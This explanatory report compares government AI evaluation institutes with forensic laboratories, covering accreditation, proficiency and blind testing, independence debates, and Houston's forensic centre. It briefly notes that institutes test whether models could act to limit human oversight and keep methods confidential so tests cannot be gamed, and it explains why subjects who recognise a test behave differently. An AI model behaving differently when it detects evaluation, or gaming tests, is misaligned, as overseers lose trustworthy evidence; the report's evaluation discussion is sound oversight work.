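# Accreditation and independence of government AI evaluation institutes: what forensic laboratories can teach

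## What AI institutes do, and what accreditation, proficiency testing and independence mean

Government AI evaluation institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI models. They mainly test for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a chemical weapon, or could act on its own in ways that limit human oversight. The United Kingdom launched the first institute, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The United States has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and before that the US AI Safety Institute. The European Union has its AI Office. Private companies (developers) build the models, and an institute usually needs a developer's cooperation to test a model properly,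 especially before release.

Crime laboratories have faced a related problem for much longer. They examine drugs, DNA, fingerprints and firearms for police and prosecutors who often already have a theory of the case, and a court needs to know that the theory did not shape the result. Forensic science has developed several safeguards: accreditation by an outside body, tests of the laboratory itself, tests disguised as ordinary casework, and separation of the laboratory from the police. Whether any of these would help an AI institute depends on what the institute does and what each safeguard can establish.

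### One evaluation, from access to report

AISI cannot test every model that companies release. In an early statement of its approach, the AI Safety Institute (2024) said it picked models by their likely risk, which it estimated from factors such as the computing power used in training and how accessible the model would be.

The institute then has to agree on access with the developer. The public version of a model is not enough, because developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal reveals little about what the model could do if someone got round it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) account of roughly its first year of testing, therefore lists what evaluators need: a "helpful only" version without refusal training, the ability to switch safeguards off, and a way to fine-tune the model (train it further on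 particular tasks). They also need regular conversations with the developer's testers and access to its internal results. AISI also wants to protect its tests, for example through a guarantee that the developer will not log them.

Before AISI staff receive a model, they write down the methods, the scoring rules, the comparisons they will make and the general form of the results. Research directors and outside advisers review these plans. AISI calls this preregistration and does it partly because a launch date may leave little time for checking later. Staff leave the exact prompts open because they can tune them only once they have the model.

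Testing starts with a light tier of automated question sets and tasks for AI agents, such as finding a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. Another language model grades many of the open-ended answers against an expert-written rubric. This tier takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. If the results are worrying or surprising, staff spend another week or two on manual work, and then perhaps several weeks on the most demanding tests. These include red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model at length, and "uplift" studies, which measure whether people do better at a task with the model than with existing tools such as internet search. AISI described the tiers as a pilot and an ideal, so not every evaluation will have followed them.

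A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, which is the prompts, tools and effort that evaluators use to bring out what the model can do. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the evaluators did not try hard enough. AISI conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to bring out the full extent of a model's abilities.

Finally, the institute reports to the developer, if possible before the model's release, so that the company can fix weak safeguards. It may also publish some findings. The AI Safety Institute planned to publish only a selection of its results, and it kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. The developer still decided whether to release the model.

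In its 2024 statement, AISI said it did not aim to designate any system "safe" and gave no warranty that its feedback was accurate. In *Early lessons*, it judged the science "too nascent" for evaluations to serve as certification. By its first anniversary, in November 2024, AISI had evaluated 16 models. It repeated then that its tests "are not 'government safety certificates'" and that it never endorses the safety of a model. But certifying a model is different from accrediting the people who test it, so a body that declines to certify models could still seek accreditation.

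### How a laboratory gets accredited, and keeps it

Accreditation is formal recognition by an outside body that a laboratory is competent to carry out particular tests. The British government has appointed the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) as its sole national accreditation body. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) is one of the main accreditation bodies in the United States. Both assess testing laboratories against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017). It covers impartiality and confidentiality, as well as a laboratory's structure, staff, equipment, choice and validation of methods, records, reports and management system.

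Under UKAS's *General Principles for the Assessment of Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2021), a laboratory applies for accreditation for a defined scope, meaning a list of the activities it wants UKAS to recognise. Accreditation for measuring alcohol in blood, for example, does not cover comparing fingerprints. The applicant may propose a kind of testing that UKAS has never accredited, but UKAS may then need a development project, which will probably cost more and take longer.

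UKAS next appoints a team with the right technical knowledge and gives the laboratory their names, so that it can object to anyone with a conflict of interest. The assessors read the procedures and records, interview staff and watch them work. UKAS says that watching real tests is the most important part. If the laboratory falls short of the standard, the assessors record a mandatory finding, and a new applicant has up to three months to fix the problem and send evidence. Assessors may discuss a remedy but may not design one, because they would then be judging their own advice. A UKAS employee who had no part in the assessment makes the final decision.

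Accreditation runs in four-year cycles, with a surveillance assessment in each of the first three years and a full reassessment in the fourth. UKAS can also visit with little or no notice, for instance after a whistle-blower's tip. If a laboratory no longer meets the requirements, UKAS can suspend all or part of its scope, normally for no more than three months, or withdraw it permanently. The laboratory must then stop issuing the affected results as accredited work and tell its customers. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17025 Testing Laboratory Accreditation* describes a similar process in the United States: application, document review, assessment, corrective action, decision, certificate.

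### Testing the testers

Proficiency testing shows whether a laboratory gets the right answer, while inspection shows assessors how it works. In a typical exercise, an organiser sends the same material to many laboratories, each reports a result, and the organiser marks each result against criteria set beforehand. This is one use of an interlaboratory comparison, in which two or more laboratories test the same or similar items. Another use is finding out how well a new method performs. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation, which coordinated accreditors worldwide until the end of 2025, distinguished proficiency testing from other comparisons by purpose. ILAC (2024) noted that in some comparisons the laboratories' competence is assumed and so is not assessed.

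Repeatability is the agreement between results when one laboratory repeats a test under the same conditions. Reproducibility is the agreement when different laboratories or examiners carry it out. A scale that always reads two grams heavy has excellent repeatability, so its owner could use it all year without noticing the error, but a second laboratory weighing the same packet would notice the discrepancy. UKAS (2026) gives this reason for outside checks in the draft of its new proficiency testing policy, saying that they are more likely to catch systematic errors that a laboratory's internal checks miss.

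Even repeatability is hard to establish for AI models. Depending on the model's settings, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. AISI said that its red-teamers usually tried each scenario only once. A single attempt may uncover a danger, but it doesn't show how closely a second attempt would match the first. Reproducibility is harder still, because two institutes may put different amounts of skill and time into elicitation.

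Under the draft policy, accredited laboratories must take part in proficiency tests or other comparisons where relevant ones exist. They plan their participation according to risk, and ILAC named forensic science among the areas that need a high level of assurance. Before UKAS will grant accreditation, an applicant must either perform satisfactorily or correct the cause of a poor result. Where no suitable scheme exists, the laboratory must show in other ways that its results are valid, for example by repeating tests or using reference materials, which are samples with well-established properties. This rule would cover an AI institute that sought accreditation before anyone had organised a scheme for model evaluations.

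The draft does not require the organiser to hide from examiners that a sample is a test. Examiners who know may take more care over it than over their routine work. A blind test prevents this because it looks like normal work, but UKAS mentions blind samples only as one example of the extra quality checks a laboratory might run internally.

### Who accredits the accreditors

Accreditation bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and other accreditation bodies check whether they meet it. According to UKAS's *International recognition and the global accreditation network*, a multinational team of more than ten evaluators reviews UKAS every four years and spends at least a week on site. The last review ended successfully in November 2024 and the next is due in November 2028. Besides reading files, such evaluators watch the accreditor's staff carry out real laboratory assessments, according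 to ILAC.

Accreditors that pass can sign a mutual recognition arrangement, under which each treats the others' accreditations as equivalent to its own. Since 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated has run the worldwide arrangement in place of ILAC and a sister body. It also organises evaluations between the regional groups of accreditors. As a result, South Korea or the United States can accept a Swiss test report without repeating the test, according to the Swiss Accreditation Service's *The accreditation network*.

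The bodies at the top of this chain take turns inspecting one another, with no final authority above them. This brings in expertise, but it also means that the evaluators are colleagues who will be evaluated themselves.

### What accreditation leaves open

Accreditation does not show that every result is right. The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, made this point in "Strengthening Oversight of Forensic Science Practice", a chapter of their 2009 report on forensic science. They wrote that accredited laboratories still make mistakes and do not always use best practice, and that accreditation means a laboratory follows an established set of standards and has a system for dealing with departures from them. Accreditation cannot stop people who break the rules on purpose, although the Academies expected it to make violations less likely over time. UKAS assessors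 tell a laboratory at the closing meeting that they may have missed problems, because an assessment covers only a sample of its work.

Accreditation also does not prove that a method is scientifically valid. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to validate their methods, which means showing that they are good enough for their intended use, and assessors review that evidence. But assessors do not carry out the research needed to establish whether, say, two people's fingerprints can look alike to an expert, or how often experts are wrong. A laboratory could follow a documented procedure faithfully for years without anyone knowing the procedure's error rate. An AI institute would have the same problem. Assessors could confirm that staff had followed their preregistered plan, but they would not establish whether a clean result in the automated tier reliably predicts a clean result in the harder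 tiers, which AISI itself listed as an open question.

Accreditation is also limited by how much forensic work it covers. When the National Academies reported, only three US states required forensic laboratories to be accredited. A 2005 census found that the main forensic accreditor had accredited 78 per cent of 351 publicly funded crime laboratories. But about two thirds of fingerprint analyses took place outside crime laboratories, in units that did not take part in accreditation.

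### Four meanings of independence

The ISO/IEC standard requires an accredited laboratory to be impartial, but not independent. It defines impartiality as "presence of objectivity", meaning that the laboratory either has no conflicts of interest or has resolved them so that they do not affect its work. The drafters took this definition from an older standard and deleted the word "independence" from its list of related terms. A laboratory must identify risks to its impartiality that arise from its ownership, management, finances or contracts, and show how it removes or reduces them. However, the standard says that such relationships do not necessarily create a risk, so a police force can own an accredited laboratory.

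People who call for an "independent" laboratory may mean any of four things. One is independence from the customer, the party that asks for the test and uses the result. The Justice Project's *Improving the Practice and Use of Forensic Science* (2008) called for this kind when it urged American states to make crime laboratories institutionally independent of police and prosecutors.

When the AI Security Institute calls itself an independent evaluator, it means independent of the party it assesses, whose interests the result may harm. The institute is not part of any developer and chooses which risks to examine, but it also works closely with the companies. It has called itself a "constructive partner" to developers, and in December 2025 it announced a deeper partnership with Google DeepMind, whose models it has tested. None of this shows that the institute has ever changed a finding to suit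 a developer, but ISO/IEC 17025 would have a laboratory record this kind of relationship as a risk and manage it.

A public laboratory may also need independence from its political superiors. The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In November 2024 it welcomed a government plan to put it on a statutory footing as a critical step towards the "power and independence" it required, which suggests that it did not think it had enough of either. By contrast, ministers cannot influence UKAS's decisions on sanctions, even though the government appointed UKAS and it may have to warn its sponsoring department of a sanction that could hurt British business.

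The last meaning of independence concerns the examiner's own judgement. Some forensic work requires interpretation, and The Justice Project warned that ordinary human psychology can then affect how examiners read the data. This influence is called contextual bias when it comes from information irrelevant to the test, such as news that the suspect has confessed. Moving a laboratory out of police headquarters does not prevent this bias if examiners still learn of the confession. An examiner in a police laboratory who never sees the case file may still judge independently.

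### Two relationships to manage

Set side by side, the two kinds of laboratory depend on different people.

| | Crime laboratory | AI institute |
|---|---|---|
| Who wants the result? | Police and prosecutors | Ministers and officials, and also the developer |
| Whom could it harm? | The suspect | The developer |
| Who supplies the item to test? | Usually the police | The developer |
| Who pays? | Often the police or another public authority | The government |
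| Who acts on the result? | Prosecutors and courts | The developer, which decides on release, and ministers, who decide on policy |

A crime laboratory is most exposed to pressure from its customer, the police, who bring the evidence, often control the budget, and will return with more cases. The suspect has no comparable influence over the laboratory. An AI institute, by contrast, depends for access on the party with the most to lose from a bad result, the developer. The developer supplies the model and technical help, and where testing is voluntary, it can offer less of both next time. It is also a customer of sorts, since it receives the findings and uses them to improve its product.

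The institute also depends on ministers, who may press it for reassuring results if they want investment from AI companies, or for alarming ones if they want new legislation.

The two relationships affect each other. Legal powers to demand access would make an institute less reliant on developers' goodwill, but would probably tie it more closely to the government that enforces them. Moving the institute out of the ministry would loosen political control, but the institute might lose some of what makes a state evaluator useful, including the national security information that AISI says it can draw on when it designs tests. Crime laboratories have a lot of experience with separation from the customer, but rather less with an assessed party that can refuse access.

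## The 2009 proposal to remove crime laboratories from police and prosecutors' control

American police departments began setting up crime laboratories in the 1920s, and most public laboratories still belong to the police or a related agency. *Independent Crime Laboratories* (Giannelli 2010) cites a 1980s survey of about 300 laboratories. Of those that replied, 79 per cent were part of a law enforcement or public safety agency, and 57 per cent examined evidence only for law enforcement officials. In February 2009 a committee of the National Academies proposed removing public crime laboratories from the control of police and prosecutors.

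### What the committee recommended

Congress ordered the study in 2005, after forensic organisations lobbied for national funding and support. The committee of forensic scientists, lawyers and other scientists met eight times in 2007 and 2008 and found problems well beyond a shortage of money. The National Academies' *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* reported that no forensic method except nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to consistently connect evidence to a particular person or source with a high degree of certainty. In his statement to the Senate, also titled *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, the committee's co-chair, the federal judge Harry Edwards (2009), admitted that he had at first assumed crime laboratories generally followed sound practices.

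The fourth of the committee's 13 recommendations aims partly to "maximize independence from or autonomy within the law enforcement community". Congress would give states and local governments "incentive funds" for "removing all public forensic laboratories", along with other forensic facilities, from "administrative control" by police agencies or prosecutors. The committee did not propose making this separation mandatory.

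The wording leaves unclear whether a laboratory would have to leave its police agency. "Removing all" suggests that it would, but "autonomy within" suggests that it could stay. A later chapter, the National Academies' *Improving Methods, Practice, and Performance in Forensic Science*, repeats that laboratories should ideally be independent of law enforcement agencies or autonomous within them. It adds that under either arrangement, the director should have an equal voice with others in the justice system, and the laboratory should set its own priorities and no longer compete with its parent agency for money. Giannelli concludes that the aim was enough autonomy to protect the laboratory's findings, whether or not it stayed in a police agency.

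The seventh recommendation would make accreditation mandatory for every forensic laboratory, public or private. Examiners would need certification to practise or testify, which would require passing written examinations and proficiency tests, among other things. The committee also wanted routine, mandatory proficiency testing that resembled real casework.

A new federal agency, the National Institute of Forensic Science, would distribute the incentive money and set the deadlines for accreditation. The committee decided against putting this agency in the Department of Justice because the department's main mission is to enforce the law, and the committee thought the potential conflict with the broader needs of forensic science was too great.

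### Pay, promotion and loyalty

A police agency that runs a laboratory has a say in who gets promoted and what equipment the laboratory can buy, so an analyst may lean towards the result the agency wants without being asked. The economist Roger Koppl treats this as a problem of incentives. Reason's *Rational Bias in Forensics*, a short post by one of his co-authors, lists the remedies they proposed: independence from law enforcement, blind proficiency testing, and separating a test from its interpretation. The argument assumes only that helpful results bring rewards more reliably than inconvenient ones do, not that analysts are dishonest. Independence changes who hands out the rewards, and blind testing exposes errors that would otherwise have no consequences for the analyst.

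Some analysts have been dishonest, however. Giannelli reports that Fred Zain falsified results in as many as 134 cases at West Virginia's state police laboratory between 1979 and 1989. Investigators found that when Zain was in doubt, his findings always incriminated the suspect. After he left for a laboratory in Texas, West Virginia prosecutors kept sending him evidence to retest because they thought his former colleagues could not reach the right results. A change in the laboratory's ownership would not have removed the prosecutors' influence, which came from their freedom to choose their examiner.

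Loyalty may also affect results even when analysts have no prospect of reward. A former director in the Illinois laboratory system said that many of its scientists had seen themselves as part of the prosecution's team. People tend to interpret ambiguous evidence in the way that suits their role, which psychologists call a role effect. This would be hard to detect from case files, because an analyst who favours one side in close calls may believe that each call was correct.

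### Experiments on context and allegiance

The best-known experiments on bias in forensic science concern fingerprints. In 2006 the psychologist Itiel Dror and his colleagues arranged for five examiners to compare a print from a crime scene with a suspect's print. The researchers told the examiners that the FBI had wrongly matched this pair after the Madrid train bombings, and that they should ignore this information. In fact, each examiner received a pair from one of their own old cases, in which they had declared a match. Only one declared a match again. Three said that the prints did not match, and one said that there was too little information to decide.

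The study had only five examiners and no comparison group that looked at old prints again without the misleading story, so some of the five might have changed their minds anyway. In a follow-up study, Dror and David Charlton again gave examiners prints that they did not know they had judged before. This time the prints came with more ordinary details, such as news that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime. According to Edwards, examiners changed their earlier conclusion in a third of the examinations that included such information.

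Other results were more reassuring. A 2009 study by Glenn Langenburg and colleagues found that outside information affected novices more than experts, who became more cautious and made fewer definite errors. But the participants knew they were being tested, so they may have been more careful than usual. In an earlier experiment by Dror's group, emotional material influenced judgements of ambiguous prints but not of clear-cut ones. The committee said that it could not fully assess the size of the problem.

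These experiments changed what examiners knew but not who employed them, so they are better evidence for keeping irrelevant information from examiners than for removing laboratories from police and prosecutors' control. One way to control what examiners know, and when, is sequential unmasking. A DNA analyst interprets the crime-scene sample and records the result before seeing the suspect's profile, so that the profile cannot influence how the analyst reads an unclear sample.

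A 2013 experiment by Daniel Murrie and colleagues tested more directly whether it matters who the examiner works for. They paid forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give the offenders higher risk scores. Since the files were the same, the apparent client seems to have affected the assessments. This is direct evidence of allegiance, but it comes from clinicians rating how dangerous a person is. A chemist identifying a powder has much less room for judgement, and a fingerprint examiner with a smudged print probably falls somewhere in between.

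### What police and prosecutors feared losing

Police chiefs, prosecutors and the Department of Justice objected to full separation. The International Association of Chiefs of Police complained that the committee had written the report without input from law enforcement practitioners. This was only partly fair, because the committee had no police executives as members but did hear testimony from law enforcement officials.

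The objectors mainly argued that investigators and laboratories need to talk to each other. A detective has to explain what question a test should answer, since the same gun could be examined for fingerprints or DNA, or test-fired. A scientist may know of a useful test the detective has not thought of. Giannelli quotes a Justice Department official who warned that complete separation could mean evidence is lost or important analyses are not done. Giannelli took this concern seriously, but pointed out that homicide detectives already work closely with medical examiners, whose offices are usually independent of the police.

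Some criminologists have taken the objection further by distinguishing errors of due process, such as convicting an innocent person, from errors of impunity, in which a guilty person escapes punishment. They think the committee worried about errors of due process and largely ignored errors of impunity. A reform that prevents a few wrongful convictions but delays thousands of tests could leave some rapists and murderers free to offend again.

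Their main example is the sexual assault kit, the set of swabs and other samples that a nurse or doctor collects from a victim. A survey covering 2002 and 2003 found nearly 170,000 kits in the United States that police had never sent to a laboratory. Many laboratories did not know that the kits existed, so the official backlogs did not include them. Cities that tackled the problem did so by bringing laboratories, detectives, prosecutors and victims' advocates together. However, most crime laboratories were already part of law enforcement when the kits piled up, so sharing an employer was evidently not enough to make laboratories and police communicate.

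The critics also point to delays in ballistics testing, which could get worse if evidence had to move between separate agencies. A national database compares images of bullets and cartridge cases from different crimes and suggests likely matches, which an examiner must then confirm under a microscope. More than 60 per cent of participating laboratories return the items to the police after taking the images, so they have to ask for them back when the database suggests a match. At 19 sites, the median time between the more recent of two linked offences and confirmation of the link was 101 days. In 65 cases with a confirmed match, the report helped to identify a suspect less than 10 per cent of the time, largely because it arrived too late. Detectives in one city with a highly regarded independent laboratory said they often did not request ballistics tests because the laboratory was so unresponsive.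 Their account covers one city, however, and the figures from the 19 sites do not compare independent laboratories with police ones.

Another concern was how independence would affect laboratories' funding. In 2002 most members of a commission on capital punishment in Illinois proposed an independent state laboratory. The minority replied that a small new agency would have to compete with much larger ones for funds and would lose the savings that came from being part of the state police. The National Academies assumed the opposite, that a laboratory would do better once it stopped competing with the rest of a police department. Giannelli thought the effect was almost impossible to predict because laboratories and their funding vary so much. Some laboratories were probably also too small to survive on their own, since the median laboratory in a 2005 census had only 16 staff.

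The Illinois minority also doubted that separation would achieve much. Police and prosecutors would still send laboratories most of their work and call the scientists as witnesses, so close relationships would develop anyway. Giannelli granted that this argument had some merit, but he saw a difference between working with someone, however often, and working for that person's boss.

The day after the report came out, the laboratory directors' professional society, ASCLD (2009), told members that it would bring opportunities for unprecedented changes to the structure of forensic science. A month later, the society's leaders sought a compromise. In a letter to the Senate, they argued that laboratories could stay where they were if the parent agency had to document how it protected their scientific autonomy. This resembles the approach of ISO/IEC 17025, which has laboratories identify and manage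 risks to their impartiality. The weakness of this approach is that an agency can have an excellent written policy on autonomy and still promote the analysts whom detectives like best, and such subtle pressure leaves little evidence for an inspector to find.

### The argument in North Dakota

These arguments came up in a dispute over one sentence of North Dakota law. The state moved its crime laboratory from the Department of Health to the Attorney General's office in 2003. That office also contains the Bureau of Criminal Investigation, so the law required the laboratory to be "administratively separated" from the bureau. In 2023 Attorney General Drew Wrigley supported a bill to delete that requirement. The North Dakota Senate's *2023 Senate Standing Committee Minutes* (2023) include testimony from both sides.

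Everyone agreed that the laboratory was in trouble. A sheriff described waits of more than six months for DNA and fingerprint results, and the laboratory could not test firearms at all. Wrigley argued that the Bureau understood police work and could help the laboratory decide which cases to handle first. He promised that the science would remain independent: a scientist would still supervise the laboratory, and the director, until then a political appointee, would gain civil service protection. He counted at least 40 state laboratories under agencies with police or prosecutorial powers, and said those states would have changed the arrangement long ago if it caused serious problems.

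Opponents blamed the delays on budget cuts. Amber Moch, a forensic scientist at the laboratory, said it had little backlog until it lost staff. The head of the state prosecutors' association also thought the real problem was resources, and that without more staff it would not matter who was in charge. Hope Olson, the laboratory's former director, recalled being asked in a murder case whether she was "in cahoots" with the Attorney General and the Bureau, and being able to answer that the two divisions were separate. Groups representing victims of sexual assault also opposed the bill. One argued that merging the two divisions would cause delays because defence lawyers would demand their own analysis of the evidence.

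The two sides disagreed most clearly about who should set priorities. Wrigley presented the Bureau's help in setting them as a benefit, whereas the National Academies had wanted laboratories to set their own, partly because bias can affect which tests they run and in what order. A police agency could shape the evidence by choosing what to test, even if it never interfered with a result.

Neither side had a good measure of whether separation improved accuracy. Wrigley said that his office knew of no case it had lost because its computer forensics experts worked for the Bureau. But courts are poor at detecting bias. Edwards had told the Senate that judges and lawyers often lack the expertise to evaluate forensic evidence, and that many defence lawyers cannot afford to challenge it. The opponents cited scandals at police laboratories elsewhere without comparing them with the record of independent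 ones. In North Dakota, separation from investigators had not protected the laboratory's budget, although nobody can say whether it would have fared better inside the Bureau.

Even critics of the bill disagreed about what the 2009 report recommended. Keith Findley, a law professor, said it called for removing the laboratory from the Attorney General's office altogether. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, said the existing arrangement already met the recommendation.

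The Senate committee voted six to none to remove the merger from the bill and replace it with $388,000 for one additional post and operating costs. The Appropriations Committee then recommended against passing the amended bill.

### A failure in a public health department

One of the bill's opponents sent the North Dakota Senate a newspaper column that listed several "horror stories" about laboratories too close to the police. One was about Annie Dookhan, a Massachusetts chemist who faked drug tests and lied about the results. According to the column, she wanted to please friends in law enforcement. Courts dismissed tens of thousands of drug cases because of her misconduct.

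Dookhan is an awkward example for supporters of separation because she worked at the Hinton laboratory, which belonged to the state's public health department, not the police. The laboratory formally had the kind of separation that the National Academies wanted, but her fraud still affected an enormous number of cases. She still made friends among the people who used her results, and she wanted their approval.

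Hiding case details from Dookhan would not have helped much either, because that guards against contextual bias in honest readings of unclear evidence, and she made results up. A second chemist retesting a random selection of her samples would have had a good chance of exposing her. So would blind tests that included packets of harmless powder, if she had reported the powder as a drug. Both checks work the same way whoever owns the laboratory.

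Giannelli describes a Florida murder case that shows a similar gap. An FBI expert's report said that the residue on two men's hands was typical of people who had fired a gun or been close to one when it went off. At the trial of one of the men, the expert testified that the defendant had fired the murder weapon. The expert later said that the prosecutor had "pushed" him, and one of the prosecutors confirmed it. The prosecutors worked for the state and the expert for a federal agency, so they had no control over his salary or career.

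The Dookhan case, which occurred in a health department laboratory, shows that separation from the police is not sufficient. It does not show that separation is useless, because one case cannot establish how often health department laboratories fail compared with police laboratories, and a police laboratory might have encouraged Dookhan even more. Giannelli, who considered independent laboratories the ideal, wanted other protections alongside greater autonomy, including notes written during the examination and fuller reports.

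### What has changed since 2009

Congress never created the National Institute of Forensic Science, so the incentive money for separation never arrived. At a hearing in March 2009, within weeks of the report, the chair of a House Committee on Science and Technology subcommittee said that he would rather build on existing federal bodies than create a new agency (*Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, 2009). The White House's later response, *Strengthening the Forensic Sciences* (2014), has sections on accreditation, certification, proficiency testing and ethics, but none on independence.

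Some states and cities acted without federal money. The Innocence Project told the North Dakota Senate that laboratories in Alabama, Rhode Island, Arkansas, Delaware and Virginia were already independent before 2009, and it credited the report with influencing several later changes. Washington, D.C. (2011), and Connecticut (2012) passed laws to create independent laboratories. North Carolina (2011) and Wisconsin (2019) separated theirs administratively from law enforcement, and Houston and Austin removed theirs from police control.

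The laboratories on the list are separated from police and prosecutors to quite different degrees. Connecticut's is a division of the Department of Emergency Services and Public Protection. Wisconsin's has its own division, with more control over hiring and purchasing, but remains in the Department of Justice. If Wrigley's count of at least 40 state laboratories was right, the large majority of states had not followed the recommendation in its stricter sense by 2023.

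Accreditation spread much further, although much of the growth came before the report. Matthew Redle, a Wyoming prosecutor, told the Senate in 2009 that the main forensic accreditor had accredited 359 laboratories by that April, which he understood to include about 90 per cent of public crime laboratories. Accreditation required less of police chiefs and prosecutors, because a laboratory could earn it while staying under their control. In arguing for the merger in North Dakota, Wrigley's deputy said that the laboratory's accreditation did not require it to be separate from the Bureau.

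## Houston: a laboratory separated from the police that tests itself blind

The Houston police laboratory gained accreditation in 2005, but the city still removed it from police control nine years later. Its successor, the Houston Forensic Science Center, then began testing its examiners with fake cases mixed in with the real ones, which accreditation does not require.

### How the police laboratory failed

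The laboratory's DNA section closed in 2002 after an audit found problems with its work. The best-known victim was Josiah Sutton, whom a jury convicted of rape in 1999 after the laboratory linked his DNA to the crime. New tests excluded him in 2003, after he had spent more than four years in custody.

The city hired Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the US Justice Department, to investigate the laboratory. His team found serious problems with DNA and blood evidence in dozens of cases from 1987 to 2002, including three death penalty cases, according to Fox News' *Houston Crime Lab Under Fire Again*. Some analysts had failed to report reliable results that might have helped show a suspect was innocent, a problem that *Fifth Report of the Independent Investigator* (Bromwich, 2006) described as pervasive. People who want laboratories separated from the police worry about this kind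 of bias. The laboratory also had more basic problems, including a leaky roof and underqualified employees who had lied about their credentials (Texas Observer, 2022).

Bromwich's team examined more than 3,500 cases and found hundreds that the laboratory had mishandled, according to an Associated Press report quoted in *Inspector* (2007). The Innocence Project's *New tests urged in audit of Houston lab* reported that Bromwich called the laboratory's blood typing and similar work between 1980 and 1992 "generally unreliable". The investigation took two years and cost $5.3 million, but it did not establish how much the bad work had mattered to the convictions. Bromwich told the Innocence Project, in *Houston lab probe leads to more questions*, that somebody still needed to find out. He wanted an independent official to review more than 600 cases. The mayor, police chief and district attorney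 all refused, according to the Innocence Project's *Special master urged for Houston crime lab review* (2007).

Part of the laboratory's recovery happened while the police still ran it. When Irma Rios took over as head, more than 30 internal affairs investigations were under way, and she told Houstonia (2015) that roughly 70 per cent of the staff resigned or lost their jobs within a few years. The Houston Police Department's *PD Response to Final Report by the Independent Investigator* (2007) quoted Bromwich's view that the laboratory had made "significant progress in shedding its troubled past". Comparing the laboratory in 2002 with the one today therefore cannot separate the effect of independence from the effects of new staff, accreditation and more money.

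### The new corporation and its remaining ties

The city created the Houston Forensic Science Center in 2012 at the police department's request, according to the centre's *Educational Resources*. In April 2014 the centre took over the department's laboratory, its crime scene unit and parts of its identification division. The centre is a local government corporation, a separate legal body that carries out a public task for the city. The mayor appoints its nine board members and the city council confirms them, according to the centre's *Board of Directors* page. The board appoints the president and other officers each year. A technical advisory group, made up largely of scientists, advises the board.

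The city, rather than the police, now controls the laboratory's budget. In the year to June 2025, the city supplied $32.1 million of the centre's $35.7 million revenue, or 90 per cent, according to the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Financial Statements and Independent Auditors' Report* (2025). The board's proposed budget goes to the city's finance director, the mayor and the council for final approval. Houston made its laboratory independent of its main customer, the police, but much less independent of its political superiors, who also fund the police.

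The police department is still the centre's main customer and owns the evidence. Since 2024 the centre has been taking over the police property room, where officers hand in what they collect. Peter Stout, the centre's president, and his deputy Amy Castillo told a city council committee that the centre would receive and preserve evidence, while the police would still make decisions about disposing of it. "It is HPD's evidence," Stout and Castillo (2026) wrote in their slides. Taking over the property room gives the laboratory more say in how evidence is packaged and stored, which it did not control before.

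ANAB accredits the centre against ISO/IEC 17025. Losing that accreditation would be serious, because Texas courts cannot admit some kinds of forensic evidence from unaccredited laboratories. When the centre wanted to add a rapid DNA test in 2026, it first had to pass an additional assessment to extend the scope of its accreditation.

The centre also publishes a good deal about its own mistakes. It holds board meetings in public and posts the papers online, and its website has a portal for discovery, the disclosure of material to the other side before a trial. Staff reported 194 nonconformances, or departures from requirements, in 2025, according to the centre's *Board of Directors Public Meeting Minutes* (2026). The quality director called this a healthy sign because it meant staff felt comfortable reporting problems. That may be right, but the count would also rise if staff made more mistakes.

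### How a fake case reaches an examiner

The blind testing programme began in September 2015 with blood alcohol tests and had spread to six sections of the laboratory by 2018. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), most of them on the centre's staff, described how it works in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*. The programme is run by the Quality Division, which reports directly to senior management and does no casework.

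Quality staff begin a fake drink-driving case with a worksheet. They take the suspect's name and date of birth from a fake-name website, choose a Houston address from an online map and invent a driving licence number. The case number comes from the police department's records system. Staff then buy tubes of blood with a certified alcohol concentration, remove the supplier's labels and put the tubes into one of the kits the centre gives police officers. They fill in the form as an officer would and seal the kit with an officer's initials.

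Staff submit the kit through the ordinary police channel, logging it in the police evidence system and taking it to the property room, where it gets a police barcode. Blood kits then go to the laboratory automatically. For most other evidence, a police officer has to request the analysis, and the examiner can see who asked. Several officers have therefore allowed quality staff to make requests in their names. Staff tell the officer about each request, because an examiner might call with a question, and an officer who didn't recognise the case could reveal that it was a blind test.

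The laboratory's case-tracking software shows only the Quality Division which cases are tests, although managers in some sections help prepare or assign them. Quality staff compare the examiner's reported result with the known answer. In a blood alcohol case, the concentration on the supplier's certificate must fall within the stated uncertainty of the reported figure. In a drug case, the examiner must name the expected substance.

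Examiners may say when they suspect that a case is a test. A correct guess earns a coffee-shop gift card, and a wrong one costs a dollar. The examiner also has to explain what gave the test away, so that quality staff can avoid repeating the mistake.

A case manager can provide a second layer of protection by dealing with the investigator, helping decide what to test and passing on only what the examiner needs. A firearms examiner, for example, would receive two bullets and the question of whether the same gun fired them, and no other details of the case. This arrangement is mainly meant to prevent contextual bias, but it also makes blind testing easier, since an examiner who never talks to the police has fewer chances to discover that a case is fake. The centre's client services and case management unit logged about 141 hours of work in April 2026, according to the *Board of Directors Meeting*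 papers for May 2026. The barrier between examiners and police was incomplete when Hundl and colleagues wrote, because examiners could still see the requesting officer's name and ask questions.

### Why announced tests are weaker evidence

Examiners can usually tell a proficiency test from a real case by its packaging and paperwork, and may take more care over it. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study that sent laboratories some samples announced as tests and others disguised as real cases. The laboratories made more errors on the disguised samples, both false positives and false negatives. Methods have improved since then, but examiners may still take more care when they know they are being tested.

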